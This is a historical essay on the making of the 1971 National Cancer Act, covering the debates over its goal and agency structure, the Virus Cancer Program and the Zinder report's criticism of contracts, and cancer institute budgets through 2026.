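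*Cure for Cancer: A National Goal* (1968), by the Denver doctor Solomon Garb, helped her decide what to do. Garb argued that researchers already had good leads and that the country should now exploit them. He drew three lessons from the space programme: money could buy scientific talent, an independent agency that reported to the president did better than one inside a department, and a clearly defined goal helped enormously. So he wanted the government to make the cure of cancer a national goal, as it had once done with putting a man into orbit. Congress could provide the money and the agency by passing a law, but it could not create a clearly defined goal that way. Garb took it for granted that "the cure of cancer" was already clearly defined.

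Lasker gave copies of the book to her friends, and in 1969 she and Garb helped set up the Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer, which shared an address with her family foundation. On 9 December the committee ran a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* headlined "Mr. Nixon: You Can Cure Cancer". Luke Quinn, a retired Air Force colonel who lobbied for Lasker in Washington, wrote the text. He quoted Sidney Farber, a Boston cancer specialist, as saying that a cure was very close and that the country lacked only the will, the money and the planning that had gone into the Moon landing. Quinn then asked why Americans shouldn't try to conquer cancer by their country's 200th birthday.

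The question in the advertisement was about trying to conquer cancer by 1976. The resolution that Rooney introduced at Quinn's request called for the conquest to be accomplished by then. The change was not based on any research finding. The closest thing to an estimate came from Senator Ralph Yarborough of Texas, who remembered experts testifying years earlier that a billion dollars a year would reveal the cause and cure of cancer within a decade. Even by that forecast, a programme that started in 1970 would have finished in 1980, four years after the target date.

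### The panel drops the date

Yarborough chaired the Senate committee that dealt with health. At Lasker's suggestion, he asked the Senate to set up a Panel of Consultants on the Conquest of Cancer, and it agreed by voice vote in April 1970. He wanted the panel to recommend what the country must do to have cures for the major forms of cancer by 1976. This goal was already narrower than Rooney's because it left out the rarer forms.

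Lasker and her allies chose the members with a new law in mind. Half were doctors and scientists. They picked veterans of Lasker's earlier campaigns and prominent Republican businessmen whom the Nixon administration would find hard to ignore. One of the businessmen, the drug company executive Elmer Bobst, was among the president's closest friends. The chairman was Benno Schmidt, a Republican lawyer who ran a New York investment firm.

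The panel's staff director, Robert Sweek, managed work on the breeder reactor, a type that produces more nuclear fuel than it uses, for the Atomic Energy Commission. In December 1969 he was driving home from a graduate seminar on how to manage domestic problems like big technical projects when he heard Garb on the radio, calling for a cancer programme like the space programme. Sweek, who was looking for a thesis topic, wrote to Garb, and by June he was running the panel's staff. His deputy had also worked for the commission, and had been a vice-president of the shipyard that built a nuclear-powered merchant ship.

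The two men had offices next to that of Carl Baker, the director of the National Cancer Institute, and Sweek gave Baker the ten-volume breeder reactor plan to study. Sweek also regularly sent the panel members reading, including criticism of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the cancer institute's parent agency, and James Webb's foreword to a history of NASA's administration. In an August memorandum, he pointed out that nobody had given these health agencies a mandate to eliminate cancer at the earliest possible time, which he thought was a serious omission.

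A month later Schmidt, Sweek, Quinn and two others agreed that the panel should recommend a new agency with the mission of conquering cancer "as a major disease at the earliest possible time". The panel's report to the Senate on 4 December 1970 used "at the earliest possible time" in place of the 1976 date. Rettig records no argument over the change, although Yarborough had opened the panel's first meeting by recommending the bicentennial date.

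The new wording was a more honest forecast, because no scientist on the panel could have defended 1976, but it was a much weaker goal. A programme with a deadline can miss it, but under the new wording, whoever is in charge when cancer is finally cured can say that no earlier time was possible. The report kept 1976 only as a date for spending. The panel asked for $400 million in the next fiscal year and for annual increases that would bring the total to between $800 million and $1 billion in 1976.

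### An agency like NASA

The panel's boldest proposal was a National Cancer Authority that would take over all the work of the cancer institute, operate outside the NIH and report to the president. The panel wrote in its report that the government had given earlier scientific projects of this size to independent agencies "with considerable success", which readers easily recognized as a reference to the Manhattan Project and NASA.

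The scientists on the panel disliked the idea of taking cancer research out of the NIH, and only five people supported it when Schmidt asked for opinions on 18 September. The members then decided to work towards unanimity instead of voting, and Schmidt spent the next few weeks winning the scientists over. By 7 October they had all accepted his draft. In that time the panel never consulted the leaders of the NIH or of the health department about removing the cancer institute from their control.

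The members were even more divided over how to manage the research. Sweek wanted experts to draw up a master plan and the government to contract out most of the work under it. He told *Science* that medical research lacked the organisation and discipline to produce spectacular results in a reasonable time. Four of the panel's scientists were furious. At a meeting a week later, Schmidt's group deleted the words "centralized control" from the draft, changed "management" to "administration" and added a passage on the importance of freedom in basic research. One member later said that the staff had been "hot for a Manhattan Project" while the scientists were defending the existing system of grants, so the panel "fudged the issue".

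The panel therefore proposed a cancer agency that would report directly to the president, as NASA did. It also recommended a national plan but did not settle how far anyone could direct the research.

### Nixon's hundred million dollars

The extra $100 million for cancer research that Nixon announced in January 1971 grew out of his budget director's worry that the government was spending too little on research in general. In December 1970 the director, George Shultz, asked the president's science adviser, Edward David, who made inquiries and heard that medical research could use another $50 million to $100 million. When asked how they would spend the money, NIH officials were inclined to give about $20 million to cancer, $20 million to heart disease and the remaining $60 million to everything else.

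The White House staff also had to consider that Senator Edward Kennedy, who might run against Nixon in 1972, was about to introduce a bill based on the panel's report. Bobst had urged the president to mention cancer in his State of the Union speech, and several other Republican businessmen had written or called. The staff recommended putting the whole sum into cancer.

Within a month the administration added cautions that the speech had lacked. On 13 February David told an assembly of medical colleges that cancer was probably many diseases, that results might take 10, 20 or even 50 years, and that the administration did not believe in "an AEC or NASA for cancer" (the AEC was the Atomic Energy Commission). Five days later, Nixon wrote in a message to Congress on health that the space programme had not needed new theoretical breakthroughs, but most medical research did, and money often could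 not force them. He still argued that cancer research was better placed than any other field to benefit from a large sum, and in May he named his version of the programme the Cancer Cure Program.

### The objections, and the panel's reply

Kennedy and Senator Jacob Javits, a New York Republican, introduced the panel's proposals on 25 January as the Conquest of Cancer Act (S. 34). The head of the new Authority would have a year to prepare a comprehensive plan. It would include schedules and cost estimates for specific measures, but not for the conquest of cancer itself.

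At the Senate hearings on 9 and 10 March, the opponents' main scientific objection was that nobody understood cancer well enough for a program like Apollo. John Cooper, president of the Association of American Medical Colleges, told the senators that scientists did not have the kind of understanding that had preceded the space effort and the atomic bomb. That year, the cancer researcher Sol Spiegelman compared an all-out effort to cure cancer with trying to land on the Moon without knowing Newton's laws.

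Senator Claiborne Pell asked Robert Marston, the director of the NIH, whether the country would have conquered cancer if it had spent the previous ten years and the Apollo budget on the disease. "Absolutely no," said Marston, because planners working with the knowledge of 1961 would have put the money in the wrong places. By this argument, a crash programme could slow the work by committing a generation of researchers to the wrong leads.

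Opponents also objected to the proposed agency. Discoveries about cancer had come from many branches of biology, and they feared that a separate Authority would cut cancer research off from the rest. They also expected advocates for other diseases to want their own agencies, and the medical director of the American Heart Association testified that his organisation would choose the same arrangement if offered it. James Shannon, who had run the NIH for thirteen years, predicted in a letter that "uncritical zealots" and experts in advertising would end up choosing the research.

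The panel argued that recent advances had made an expanded effort timely. James Holland, a panel member from the Roswell Park cancer institute in Buffalo, listed these advances for the senators. Molecular biologists had learned how cells store and pass on genetic information, so they could now look for what went wrong in cancer cells. Researchers had proved that viruses caused cancers in animals from frogs to monkeys, and they expected to prove the same in people soon. They had also found signs that the immune system responded to several cancers, and they had 32 drugs with some useful effect.

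These were real advances, but they did not show that a cure was near. The virus evidence came from animals, and the panel acknowledged in its scientific report that it had only hypotheses about humans. The report listed 103 promising areas, including 23 in immunology and 22 in cancer cell biology. A list that long suggests an active field whose researchers did not yet know which lead was the important one. By contrast, Serber's audience at Los Alamos had started from a single reaction in a known metal. Rettig found the report modest compared with the recommendations, which he thought did not follow from it. He noted that neither Congress nor the scientific community ever examined the report closely. Its editor, Joseph Burchenal, admitted that it had been put together in a hurry.

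Schmidt answered the complaint about the space programme differently. He told the senators that the panel was comparing the two efforts only in how they were organised, and that cancer research needed the independence in planning and budgeting that NASA had enjoyed. The distinction was fair, but his allies did not keep to it. Anna Rosenberg Hoffman, a former assistant secretary of defense who sat on the panel, closed its testimony the same morning by asking the Senate to make the bill "our next 'man on the moon'".

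### Agreement about the goal

Rettig's most important observation about the hearings is that the two sides agreed on the goal and fought over organisation. The Surgeon General, who presented the administration's case against the Authority, assured the senators that the differences were small. Elliot Richardson, the health secretary, wrote to Kennedy that the department's objectives were "identical in intent" with those of S. 34. Nobody challenged the panel's claim that cancer deserved a higher priority, or asked it to justify the sums. Many scientists doubted that any great opportunity existed, but they kept quiet because they thought they had already lost the argument.

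Witnesses had reason not to ask what "conquest" meant. Republican senators who resisted the bill came to fear that voters would think them "in favor of cancer". The medical schools also had an interest in larger research budgets, as Kennedy pointed out. Research money made up $540 million of the $770 million they had received from the federal government in one recent year. A witness who asked about the goal would have been questioning both a popular cause and a source of his colleagues' income, but he could defend the NIH's place in the organisation chart without doing either.

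The senators' quarrel over organisation was indirectly about whether a cure was feasible. A separate agency made sense to someone who believed cancer was ready for a directed assault, while someone who thought the answer might turn up anywhere in biology had good reason to keep the institutes together. But the senators could compromise on reporting lines without establishing how close a cure was.

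The hearings did produce one measurable goal. Farber told the senators that doctors were curing about a third of cancer patients and could cure half if every patient received the diagnosis and treatment already available at the best centres. Representative Paul Rogers of Florida gave almost the same figures when the House hearings opened in September. In Rettig's account, nobody proposed making this the programme's target. It would have been a modest one, since it depended mostly on spreading existing knowledge and would still have left half of all patients uncured. On the day the House hearings opened, Rogers also discovered that the administration had phased out several programmes for spreading this knowledge in 1970, the year before it asked for an extra $100 million for research.

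### Two bills and two votes

By late March the separate agency looked likely to fail in Kennedy's own subcommittee, because scientists had been writing to their senators against it. Then in mid-April the advice columnist Ann Landers gave a whole column to S. 34. She asked why a country that could put a man on the Moon could not find a cure for cancer, and told readers to send their senators the message "Vote for S. 34". By mid-May, 250,000 to 300,000 letters had arrived, and later estimates put the total near a million. Senator Alan Cranston of California received 60,000 in five weeks. Senate secretaries who had to answer the letters put up signs that read "Impeach Ann Landers".

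Nixon responded on 11 May with a bill, S. 1828, for a cancer programme inside the NIH whose director would report to him. Schmidt, the White House and the senators then negotiated a compromise for an independent agency within the NIH, but with its budget and orders coming from the president. Kennedy let the bill keep the administration's number but replaced its contents with most of his own bill's. He even let Peter Dominick, the Republican who had opposed S. 34, present the revised bill to the Senate.

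The Senate passed the bill on 7 July by 79 votes to 1. Gaylord Nelson of Wisconsin, the lone opponent, had co-sponsored S. 34 but had come to believe that a separate agency would damage medical research. He attributed his colleagues' votes to the mail, a prestigious panel and about an hour of debate. Cranston shared many of his objections but voted for the bill, explaining that "we must conquer cancer".

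In the House, the health subcommittee belonged to Rogers, whom Lasker's allies had largely ignored. He knew the NIH well and did not want to break it up. He also did not care to approve a bill so closely identified with Kennedy. So he delayed the hearings until September and introduced his own bill, which the Association of American Medical Colleges helped him to draft. It kept the cancer institute in the NIH, gave heart disease, lung disease and stroke a share of the new priority, and let the institute's director send his budget request straight to the president. (Quinn learned that he had cancer of the liver just as these hearings began. He went on working on the legislation from his hospital bed, but did less and less.)

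Rogers's subcommittee was more sceptical than the Senate. Richardson, who had opposed a separate agency in the spring, now had to defend an independent agency inside another agency, which Representative James Symington called "a distinction without a difference". Representative Richardson Preyer said that if this was a crash programme, it was one for cancer research, not cancer cures. That came close to rewriting the goal, and a promise of research would have been easier to keep. The House eventually passed a cancer bill by 350 votes to 5, and the two chambers had to reconcile their versions.

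Yarborough and then Kennedy sponsored a Conquest of Cancer Act, Nixon proposed a Cancer Cure Program, and Rogers sponsored a set of National Cancer Attack Amendments. The law that Nixon signed in December 1971 was titled the National Cancer Act, with no mention of a conquest, cure or attack.

### What the Act created

Rogers won on the question that had taken up most of the year, and the cancer institute stayed in the NIH, though with powers that no other institute had. Jonathan Rhoads, a surgeon who had served on the panel, described the changes in *The Impact of the National Cancer Act*, and the National Cancer Institute's *The 1971 National Cancer Act* (2004) adds some details.

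| | Before the Act | Under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Budget request | Four or five levels of officials could cut it before the president saw it | The director sends the whole request to the president |
| Advice | A council advised only on grants to outside researchers | A National Cancer Advisory Board of 18 scientists and lay members, whom the president appoints, advises on all the institute's work |
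| Reports on progress | No direct line to the White House | A three-member President's Cancer Panel reports to the president every year |
| Comprehensive cancer centres | Three models, in New York, Houston and Buffalo | At least 15 |

The Act also gave the director, now a presidential appointee, broad authority to open new centres and training programmes, and it called for a national plan. Baker and his colleagues had begun a large planning effort in the summer, before the House held its hearings.

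Several of these provisions are easy to check, since anyone can count fifteen centres or see whether the budget request reached the president uncut. But the drafters set no date for the conquest of cancer and no test of whether it had happened. DeVita quotes one provision that comes near to describing the intended outcome. The institute was to build, "in so far as feasible", a network that would apply the results of research to reduce the number of people who get cancer, suffer from it and die of it. The drafters did not say how large the reduction should be, so a fall of one per cent would have been enough, and "in so far as feasible" meant that the network itself was not an absolute requirement.

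The President's Cancer Panel therefore had to judge progress towards a goal that nobody had defined. According to the National Cancer Institute, the panel's three members were to appraise the programme's progress independently, and their access to the president made them more likely to be heard than most advisers. They could establish whether the institute was spending its money promptly and building its centres, and whether officials were getting in its way. But to say how much of cancer the country had conquered, they would have to choose the measure themselves.

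Nixon never set a deadline for curing cancer. At the signing, according to The Cancer Letter's *A commitment to hope*, he said he hoped that people would look back on the Act as the most significant action of his administration. Twenty years later, in his contribution to *The Impact of the National Cancer Act*, he recalled the hope of soon finding "a complete cure" and acknowledged that cancer was not a single disease with a single cure. He also wrote that the conquest of cancer could be the century's greatest victory if it came before 2000.

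## Planning a cure: the National Cancer Plan and the Virus Cancer Program

The National Cancer Act called for a national plan, and Carl Baker, the director of the National Cancer Institute, already had a method for writing one. According to *Cancer Crusade* (Rettig, 1977), Baker took up research management in the late 1950s, when he ran an evening discussion group that spent its first year on the history and philosophy of science and its second on management. When he became the institute's head of planning in 1961, he felt that its staff were unclear about their objectives. He recruited Louis Carrese, a young industrial sociologist, and together they devised what they called the convergence technique.

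### From missiles to research

Engineers already had good methods for planning large projects. The best known was the Program Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT), which the US Navy developed in the late 1950s for its Polaris missile. Planners list every task, note which tasks have to finish before others can start, and estimate how long each will take. The longest chain of dependent tasks determines the earliest date the missile can be ready. If a task on that chain slips by a month, so does the missile, while tasks elsewhere can slip a little without delaying it.

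In *The Convergence Technique*, Carrese and Baker (1967) discussed the difficulty of applying such methods directly to research and proposed a version that planners could use. The planners first write down the programme's objectives in detail. They then compare possible approaches, choose which to favour, and name the projects that each one needs. They put the projects in the order that the logic of the research requires, and chart the research against the staff, equipment, buildings and money it will use. Baker later recalled that he and Carrese also tried to define the criteria and data that managers would need at each decision.

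The planners left out PERT's tight time estimates because nobody could say how long a discovery would take. A manager could see from the chart what should come next but not when the last step would be finished, so nobody could show that a programme was running late.

The method also assumed that the planners knew what the steps were. That was reasonable for cancer drugs, to which the institute applied it in 1965, because drug testers already followed a fixed sequence. They obtained chemicals, tried each one on animal tumours, checked the promising ones for poisonous effects, looked for a suitable dose in people and then ran trials. Each step had its own test, so a manager could drop a chemical without understanding how cancer works. But the chart's usefulness still depended on the quality of the tests. Stuart Sessoms, who ran the drug programme, had said in 1960 that it was "fantastic to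 expect" three mouse tumours to predict the results for dozens or hundreds of human cancers.

In February 1963 Ray Bryan, who chaired the institute's task force on human cancer viruses, listed four steps for the virus research: detect a candidate virus, grow it in the laboratory, prove that it caused tumours, and establish that it caused cancer in people. Some known viruses could go straight to the third step. But the task force was most interested in leukaemia, and nobody had found a human virus like those that caused leukaemia in chickens and mice. The drug testers already had many chemicals to test, while the virus researchers did not know whether the virus they were looking for existed.

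### A plan for the whole disease

Baker's staff extended this kind of planning to all of cancer after Congress took up the legislation. About 250 scientists met in forty panels to help write the National Cancer Program Plan. Its single goal, which echoed the Act, was to reduce the incidence, morbidity (illness) and mortality of cancer. The plan set seven objectives under that goal and thirty-five approaches to research under those objectives.

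Only the lower levels of the plan were detailed. Like the Act, the plan gave no figure or date for the reduction in cancer, so planners could not work out the size of the programme from its goal, as the size of the Oak Ridge plants had been worked out from the weight of a bomb. They did estimate the resources that the research would need, but based the estimates on the work that scientists thought worth doing. The goal was also so broad that few cancer projects could have fallen outside it.

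Some scientists disliked the whole idea. Baker records that at a 1971 meeting of prominent researchers about the coming expansion, the cell biologist Harry Eagle repeated his 1962 argument that scientific advances come from individual effort.

Rettig found that the finished plan helped the institute explain its programme to Congress but hardly governed its daily work. A March 1974 notice to contractors, printed in The Cancer Letter (*Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants*), supports him. The institute wanted an outside firm to read its existing grants, contracts and laboratory projects, along with cancer research funded by other bodies, and sort them into categories. If managers had been choosing projects from the plan, they would already have known where most of their own projects belonged. The institute also intended to modify the plan continuously as new findings came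 in, which was sensible for research but made it difficult to show that the institute had departed from the plan.

### The search for a human cancer virus

The Virus Cancer Program was a better test of planned discovery because it had a narrower aim. The idea that viruses could cause cancer was old. The historian Robin Scheffler, who wrote *A Contagious Cause* about the American hunt for cancer viruses, recounted its history in an interview with the Cancer History Project. Around 1910 Peyton Rous of the Rockefeller Institute ground up a hen's tumour, passed it through filters fine enough to stop bacteria, and found that the liquid still gave healthy chickens tumours. Few people thought this had much to do with human cancer, since patients did not seem to catch the disease from one another.

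Interest in cancer viruses revived in 1953, when other laboratories confirmed that a virus caused leukaemia in mice. In 1958 Congress gave the institute an extra $1 million for research on them. The aim, according to Baker's *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute's Viruses and Cancer Programs*, was to find out whether viruses caused any human tumours and, if so, whether vaccines could prevent them. Baker helped to plan and run the work, so his account is partisan, but it reprints many of the internal memoranda from the time.

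The institute first meant the search to be short. Kenneth Endicott, Baker's predecessor as director, set up the task force in September 1962 and wrote that such groups should normally finish within about three to five years. At its first meeting, Frank Horsfall of the Sloan-Kettering Institute in New York doubted that there was any satisfactory systematic way to discover unknown things. He advised the group to expand the effort to improve the chance of a discovery. Bryan replied that they could do this by relieving scientists of routine work such as screening specimens and keeping animals.

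In December Robert Huebner, a government virologist, raised a deeper difficulty, pointing out that scientists had first isolated most of the newer human viruses in situations that gave little hint of the diseases they caused. If cancer viruses were similar, someone might already have found one without realising that it caused cancer, and a plan that started with tumours and looked for viruses in them could miss it.

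In February 1963, Bryan wrote that if a few years of substantial effort failed to find a leukaemia virus, this would not prove that no such virus existed, and would only call for a reassessment of the methods. He was logically right, but this meant that finding a virus would show that the programme had succeeded, while no result would show that it had failed. The managers had not said how much unsuccessful searching should make them stop.

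In July 1964 Endicott asked for a special $10 million for leukaemia, and Congress provided it. The evidence for a human virus was suggestive at best. Electron microscopes had shown particles that looked like viruses in the blood of roughly a third of 51 leukaemia patients, but appearance alone does not establish what a particle is or does. Scheffler searched the scientific literature and congressional testimony for a discovery or scientific agreement that had justified spending so much, and found neither. He likened the result to a Moonshot with "a rocket for a planet people couldn't agree was even out there".

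He thinks the polio vaccine had a lot to do with it. The charity behind the polio campaign had reached an ambitious goal faster than most experts predicted, and its success left skilled virologists looking for another problem. Polio researchers, however, had known for decades that a virus caused the disease. Baker instead argued for the cancer program on the grounds of urgency, counting off at meetings how many people had died of cancer in the past few minutes. The institute set out to prepare for every stage at once, from finding the virus to mass-producing the vaccine. The Manhattan Project took a similar approach, but its managers already knew that uranium would fission.

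Baker, Carrese and the virologist Frank Rauscher drew up the first convergence plan in three weeks, and the institute's outside advisory council endorsed it enthusiastically in October 1964. The programme widened before it had reached its first target. In 1967 the institute added a search for viruses in solid tumours, and in 1968 it merged the two efforts into the Special Virus Cancer Program. In fiscal year 1971 the institute spent $31.2 million on virus contracts, 40 per cent of its total contract spending.

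### Contracts, grants and the Zinder report

The contracts made the programme unpopular with many university scientists. Under a grant, scientists propose projects, other scientists judge them, and the government pays for the good ones, whereas under a contract the government decides what it wants and pays someone to supply it. Endicott thought grants suited basic research, where the scientist is the best guide to what to study, and contracts suited a complex programme whose parts had to fit together. Many scientists thought their peers should review contracts too, and that the institute should use contracts sparingly, for purchases such as laboratory animals.

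Endicott wanted to keep outsiders away from contracts because they had slowed the drug programme. By the late 1950s it had more than 300 outside advisers, and their committees had nearly stopped it from making decisions. Endicott used President Kennedy's 1962 directive on advisers with conflicts of interest to abolish the outside panels, whose members were often connected with the contracts they reviewed. Mary Lasker and Sidney Farber fought him over this. In October 1965 Lasker persuaded a Senate ally to require the advisory council to approve every contract, but the health secretary got the wording removed within two days. In 1966 a committee appointed by the secretary sided with Endicott, recommending that the council approve the programmes and leave individual contracts to the managers.

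Baker later had a related quarrel with the rest of the National Institutes of Health over promotions. The scientific directors of all the institutes judged his staff largely by their published papers, and people who managed contracts had less time to write them.

By 1973 people inside the institute, as well as in the universities, were criticising the virus programme. The National Cancer Advisory Board, created by the 1971 Act, asked a committee of nine under the geneticist Norton Zinder to review it. The Cancer Letter reported the committee's findings in March 1974. The groups that reviewed contracts consisted mostly of people who held generous contracts themselves, and new members tended to become contractors. Until the previous June, contractors had often sat on the committees that reviewed their own contracts. Zinder's committee found that the procedures were "full of conflicts of interest".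 Twelve years earlier, Endicott had removed outside reviewers with the stated aim of avoiding such conflicts.

The committee also objected to the concentration of money. The programme spent $42 million on 131 contracts in a single year (fiscal 1972 according to the newsletter, 1973 according to the institute). The National Institutes of Health as a whole spent $120 million on about 2,000 virology grants in fiscal 1972, including about $58 million for cancer-related work. The average contract was therefore worth more than five times the average grant. Contractors also produced supplies and ran tests for other laboratories, which explains some of the difference, but the programme still reached only a small fraction of the scientists in the field.

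The committee traced part of the trouble to the programme's goal. It said the targets had become fuzzy since 1964 while funds kept growing, and that the programme "seems to have become an end in itself, its existence justifying its further existence". This can happen when a programme has no rule for stopping and its contractors judge its progress.

Still, Zinder's committee thought the level of spending was appropriate and that viruses probably did cause some human cancers. It recommended ending all the current contracts over three years and letting anyone, including the existing contractors, compete for new ones. Scientists from outside the institute were to form a majority on each review group, and at first most of them were to come from outside the programme. The committee wanted to keep the office that supplied viruses, cells and animals, and to open it to every qualified scientist.

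The programme's staff wrote a reply, part of which appears in a June 1974 newsletter held by the Cancer History Project (1974). They described the basic issue as whether contracts were the best way to support the research. This was narrower than the committee's question, since a badly run grant system could have conflicts of interest too. The board told a small group led by board member Harold Amos to watch the programme for at least another year.

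That month the dispute reached national television. According to The Cancer Letter, the Nobel laureates Arthur Kornberg and Salvador Luria told NBC viewers that basic research was paying for the cancer programme, and members of the advisory board partly agreed. Around 1977, witnesses at congressional hearings were still arguing about contracts and grants, which The Cancer Letter dismissed as a rehash. In July 1978 the institute's new director, Arthur Upton, was still sending an ad hoc committee's report on the programme, with the staff's comments, to people who had read about it in the press, including the geneticist Joshua Lederberg (Upton 1978). By 1982 people were discussing the programme in the past tense.

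### What the money bought

The programme found no virus that caused human cancer in general and produced no vaccine. But nearly everyone who has studied it thinks some of the money was well spent. The evidence for this varies in quality.

The strongest evidence concerns the supply of research materials. When the institute began testing the cell cultures that laboratories were using, about a quarter of the 102 specimens were contaminated, and two-thirds of the sixteen laboratories had sent in at least one bad sample. Scientists had been publishing work without knowing about the contamination. The institute paid contractors to produce clean cells, standard viruses and antibodies in large amounts, although many academics doubted that commercial firms could make them well enough. Zinder's committee, which had no reason to flatter the programme, judged this service absolutely necessary and complained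 that good scientists outside the programme could not get the materials.

A second link is the study of retroviruses, which store their genes as RNA and copy them into DNA when they infect a cell. The programme distributed large quantities of reverse transcriptase, the enzyme that does the copying, which other scientists used to study and copy genes. It also distributed mutant forms of Rous's chicken virus that multiplied at both 34 and 41 degrees but turned cells cancerous only at 34. Researchers could therefore distinguish the part of the virus that caused cancer from the part that reproduced it, and they traced the cancer to a single gene, *src*.

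In 1969 Huebner and his colleague George Todaro proposed that normal cells contain cancer genes that are usually switched off, and that radiation, chemicals or ageing can turn them on. Huebner thought that some of these genes had come from viruses. Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus later showed that such genes are normally present in our chromosomes and need not come from viruses. The search for an infectious cause had helped to show that the important genes were the patient's own. The enzyme that *src* makes is a tyrosine kinase, and imatinib, a leukaemia drug that American regulators approved in 2001, blocks another enzyme in the same family. The drug drew on thirty years of work by many laboratories, so the programme deserves only part of the credit for it.

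Most claims that the virus programme helped AIDS research were made in hindsight. In 1999 Stephen O'Brien, a geneticist at the institute, said that the money put into the programme had enabled scientists to recognise that a virus caused AIDS and to see how it worked. Anthony Fauci, who directed the government's institute for infectious diseases, said that knowledge of AIDS came from creative people who had studied the relations between viral genes, cell genes and cancer. Baker quotes both men in defence of his programme, but in that passage Fauci credits the scientists and does not mention the contracts. There is still good reason to think the programme and the AIDS research were connected, because HIV is a retrovirus, and Robert Gallo and others at the institute had been working on human leukaemia viruses, which are also retroviruses.

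Other claims about the programme go too far. Baker wrote that it laid the groundwork for molecular biology, and according to Rauscher's obituary in The Cancer Letter, its discoveries form the basis of modern molecular genetics. But biologists had known the structure of DNA since 1953 and had largely worked out the genetic code by the mid-1960s, when the programme was just starting.

James Watson, who shared the Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA and sat on the institute's advisory board, was scornful of much cancer research. According to Scheffler, he called clinical research second-rate in some speeches and fourth-rate in others. Yet in 1982 he told Vincent DeVita, then the institute's director, that the public was being unfair in calling the virus programme a failure, because most viral cancer genes probably had human counterparts. His defence carries weight because he did not praise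 the cancer effort as a whole. But he was also defending his own field, since he directed Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, which worked on tumour viruses.

Nobody can be certain what would have happened without the contracts. Scheffler believes that the links between retroviruses and the genetics of cancer would probably have taken much longer to emerge. But the grant system was already spending more on cancer-related virology than the programme, and some of the same people would surely have found money there. Grants would have been less likely to produce the programme's supplies, because few university scientists would have applied for one to breed clean mice for everyone else.

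### Did targeting fail?

People who shared Horsfall's doubts could point to the programme's failure to find the virus as proof that nobody can plan a discovery. Its defenders could answer that it still produced useful science because the managers did not insist on the original target. If the institute had kept to the time limit it set in 1962, the task force would have closed by 1967, two years before Huebner and Todaro published their theory.

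Both sides are partly right, but neither describes the goal quite correctly. The programme began with a definite target, a human cancer virus and a vaccine against it. The goal drifted and became open-ended as the institute added new tumours and more money without deciding whether the first search had failed. This kept money going both to work that later proved valuable and to contractors whose work Zinder's committee thought poor. Under the committee's remedy, the institute could keep a broad interest in viruses and cancer but would make everyone compete for the money, so it could have the benefits of an open goal without almost automatic renewals.

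Planning also worked better for supplying materials than for finding viruses, because managers could specify a clean cell culture, order ten thousand and send back the bad ones, but could not specify an unknown virus. Bryan's answer to Horsfall, that the institute should relieve scientists of routine work, described the programme's most dependable achievement more accurately than the convergence charts did.

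A cancer vaccine did eventually come from a different line of research. In 1978 Upton gathered eminent scientists to assess the institute's progress. Scheffler recounts an exchange there between David Baltimore, who had won a Nobel Prize for his part in discovering reverse transcriptase, and Baruch Blumberg, who had won one for discovering the hepatitis B virus. New evidence suggested that Blumberg's virus might be linked to liver cancer. Baltimore doubted that anyone could develop a meaningful vaccine before scientists understood how the infection led to cancer, and Blumberg replied that people made vaccines without knowing such things all the time. Baltimore ended the argument, in Scheffler's paraphrase, by saying that even preventing every case of liver cancer in sub-Saharan Africa would not fulfill the institute's mandate to deal with cancer at home. The hepatitis B vaccine has since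 become one of the world's most important ways of preventing cancer.

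## Money and oversight after 1971

The panel had asked for $400 million for the cancer programme in fiscal 1972 and at least $800 million by 1976, and Congress came close to providing that much. In the United States, a law authorises spending up to a ceiling, and Congress decides separately each year how much to appropriate. The figures for the National Cancer Institute, in millions of dollars, were as follows:

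| Fiscal year | Ceiling in the law | Institute's own request | Appropriation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | – | – | 233 |
| 1972 | 420 | – | 379 |
| 1973 | 530 | – | 492 |
| 1974 | 640 | 640 | 527 |
| 1975 | 804 | 750 | 692 |
| 1976 | 899 | 899 | 762 |
| 1977 | 1,074 | 948 | 815 |

The ceilings and appropriations come from *The National Cancer Act of 1971*, the last chapter of Rettig's history, and the requests come from the National Cancer Institute's *Budget Fact Book for Fiscal Year 2024*. When the government moved the start of its budget year from July to October in 1976, the institute received another $153 million for the three months in between. The appropriation grew to three and a half times its original size in six years, while consumer prices rose by about half. Congress appropriated 90 per cent of the ceiling in 1972 but only 76 per cent in 1977, so the enthusiasm was already cooling.

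For 1974 and 1976, the institute requested almost exactly the maximum the law allowed. Either the ceiling influenced its estimate of what research needed, or Congress had based the ceiling on the institute's own figures.

### A budget with no last year

The appropriation reached $1 billion in 1980 and then stayed just under that for three years. Between 1977 and 1983 it rose by 21 per cent while consumer prices rose by more than 60 per cent, a real cut of about a quarter. It then rose every year until 2003, when it reached $4.6 billion. Much of that growth came in the last five years, when Congress doubled the budget of the whole NIH.

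Since then the institute's budget has mostly failed to keep up with inflation. The Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026) converts the NIH's budget into 2024 dollars using a price index for research salaries, supplies and equipment. The same conversion applied to the cancer institute's budget gives about $8.5 billion in 2003, $6.4 billion in 2015, $7.6 billion in 2023 and $7.0 billion in 2026. The 2026 appropriation was $7.35 billion, the highest ever before adjusting for inflation, but it buys about 18 per cent less research than the 2003 budget did.

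The Cancer Letter's *Curing cancer or curbing immigration* (2025) puts federal investment in cancer research since 1971 at $180 billion, or about $322 billion adjusted for inflation. No year's funding looks like the end of a project. The National Cancer Institute's mission is now to support research that advances knowledge and helps people live longer, healthier lives, which it could do for as long as people get cancer.

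### The by-pass budget

Under the 1971 Act, the cancer institute's director sends a budget request to the president. The NIH and the health department may comment on it but cannot change it. People called this request the by-pass budget, and its official name is now the professional judgment budget. The president then makes a separate request to Congress, which can compare the two.

The by-pass budget is the director's yearly estimate of how much money the institute could use well, an amount that Nixon's speech had left open. Nobody has to weigh it against spending on heart disease or against the deficit, and Rettig pointed out that no official between the institute and the White House could any longer balance cancer against the rest of medical research. A senator moved to abolish the arrangement in the spring of 1976, but the Senate refused.

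The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the National Cancer Institute's *Comparison of the Professional Judgment Budget, President's Budget, and Enacted Appropriations*.

| Fiscal year | By-pass budget | President's request | Congress gave | Share of by-pass budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1,055 | 937 | 1,000 | 95% |
| 1984 | 1,074 | 987 | 1,082 | 101% |
| 1996 | 3,640 | 1,994 | 2,251 | 62% |
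| 2003 | 5,690 | 4,674 | 4,622 | 81% |
| 2010 | 7,193 | 5,150 | 5,103 | 71% |
| 2021 | 6,928 | 5,881 | 6,560 | 95% |
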